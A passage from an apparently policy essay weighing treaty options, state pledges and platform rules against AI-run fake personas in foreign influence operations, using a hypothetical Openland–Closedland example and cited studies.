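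Closedland's government may also care much more about foreign personas than the table suggests. If it believed that a few of them could start a revolt, it might put the harm at 200 and strongly support a treaty. It would probably want the treaty to cover real dissidents and foreign broadcasters too, much as Moscow used the 1936 broadcasting convention. Openland would then have to decide whether protection from AI personas was worth helping Closedland silence those dissidents and broadcasters.

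### Four ways to reach an agreement

A treaty limited to fraud would attract the most members. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) found 127 prohibitions in the AI rules it examined. They were concentrated in areas such as manipulation and children's safety, where older laws already banned the underlying conduct and named an enforcer. Extending such a law to AI takes only an amendment.

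Even fraud laws differ between countries, however. Wang (2024), in *Global (re-)framing of cybercrime*, explains that a cybercrime treaty among former Soviet states doesn't require its members to punish online fraud and forgery, because their criminal laws differ too much. Wang therefore recommends starting with a minimum that states can accept. The Hanoi Convention has already set that minimum for AI fraud, so another treaty could add little beyond faster payment freezes and better access to companies' evidence, and it would do nothing about the four hundred citizens.

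Like-minded countries could go further by forming a club, which is how Wang describes the existing cybercrime treaties, because their benefits go mostly to members. The club could make it a crime to run fifty or more undisclosed personas, set a maximum sentence of more than a year so that extradition is possible, and protect foreigners as the 1929 convention does. If Denmark and South Korea had both belonged, a Danish court could have considered extraditing the consultant for inventing 500 voters as well as for defaming a candidate. Members that trusted each other's courts would also find it easier to agree on exceptions for satire and anonymous dissidents.

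Operators could still move to a country outside the club. The United States might stay out because of its constitutional protection of free speech, and many of the platforms that hold the evidence are American. Wang also warns that states with no part in making a rule may sideline it. A club would therefore deter operators who want to keep living in a member country, such as a consultant in Copenhagen, but would do little to stop a contractor in St Petersburg.

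Governments could instead promise not to run such personas themselves. *Generative Language Models and Automated Influence Operations* (2023) argues that norms sometimes stop states from doing things that a cost-benefit calculation would favour. One of its examples is that no country has used nuclear weapons since Hiroshima and Nagasaki. That example makes a pledge on personas look stronger than it would be, because a government could run personas secretly but couldn't hide its use of a nuclear weapon.

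A pledge would need to be narrow enough for people to recognise a breach. Governments might promise not to use AI to pose as another country's citizens during its elections or a health emergency. This would not stop Closedland, but it would have given critics in Manila and Washington a specific promise to hold the Pentagon to when Reuters exposed the American campaign against the Sinovac vaccine.

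In the two-country example, Openland would lose 30 by making this promise alone. The real loss might be much smaller, because a government whose personas persuade hardly anyone gives up little when it stops using them.

Of these options, only technical rules for AI companies and platforms could work against a foreign government without its consent. A platform can close an account without knowing whether a student or an intelligence officer runs it. Schroeder and colleagues recommend continuous monitoring for coordinated accounts, with public audits, and optional "AI shields" that label or hide posts from likely swarms. Because the monitoring detects coordination, no official has to decide whether a post about taxes is true.

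Unlike the photocopier makers that helped the central banks, platforms can lose business by cooperating, because fake accounts inflate the activity figures that attract advertisers. Schroeder and colleagues therefore doubt that voluntary measures will be enough. They suggest imposing legal duties and having advertising markets and app stores exclude platforms that don't comply. They also warn that governments could use such powers to punish platforms they dislike, so an independent body would be a better judge of compliance than a minister.

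Rules for AI companies would be less effective, since a determined operator can download a model and run it on their own computers. The rules could still stop careless operators and force others to use worse tools. Controls on account registration matter more because every persona needs an account, whichever model writes its posts.

If platforms came to rely on personhood credentials, a treaty could help by setting common standards for issuers, arranging inspections, and specifying when platforms should stop trusting a country's credentials. A government whose citizens and businesses depended on foreign platforms would have a strong reason to keep its issuer honest. Closedland, which already blocks those platforms, would have much less to lose.
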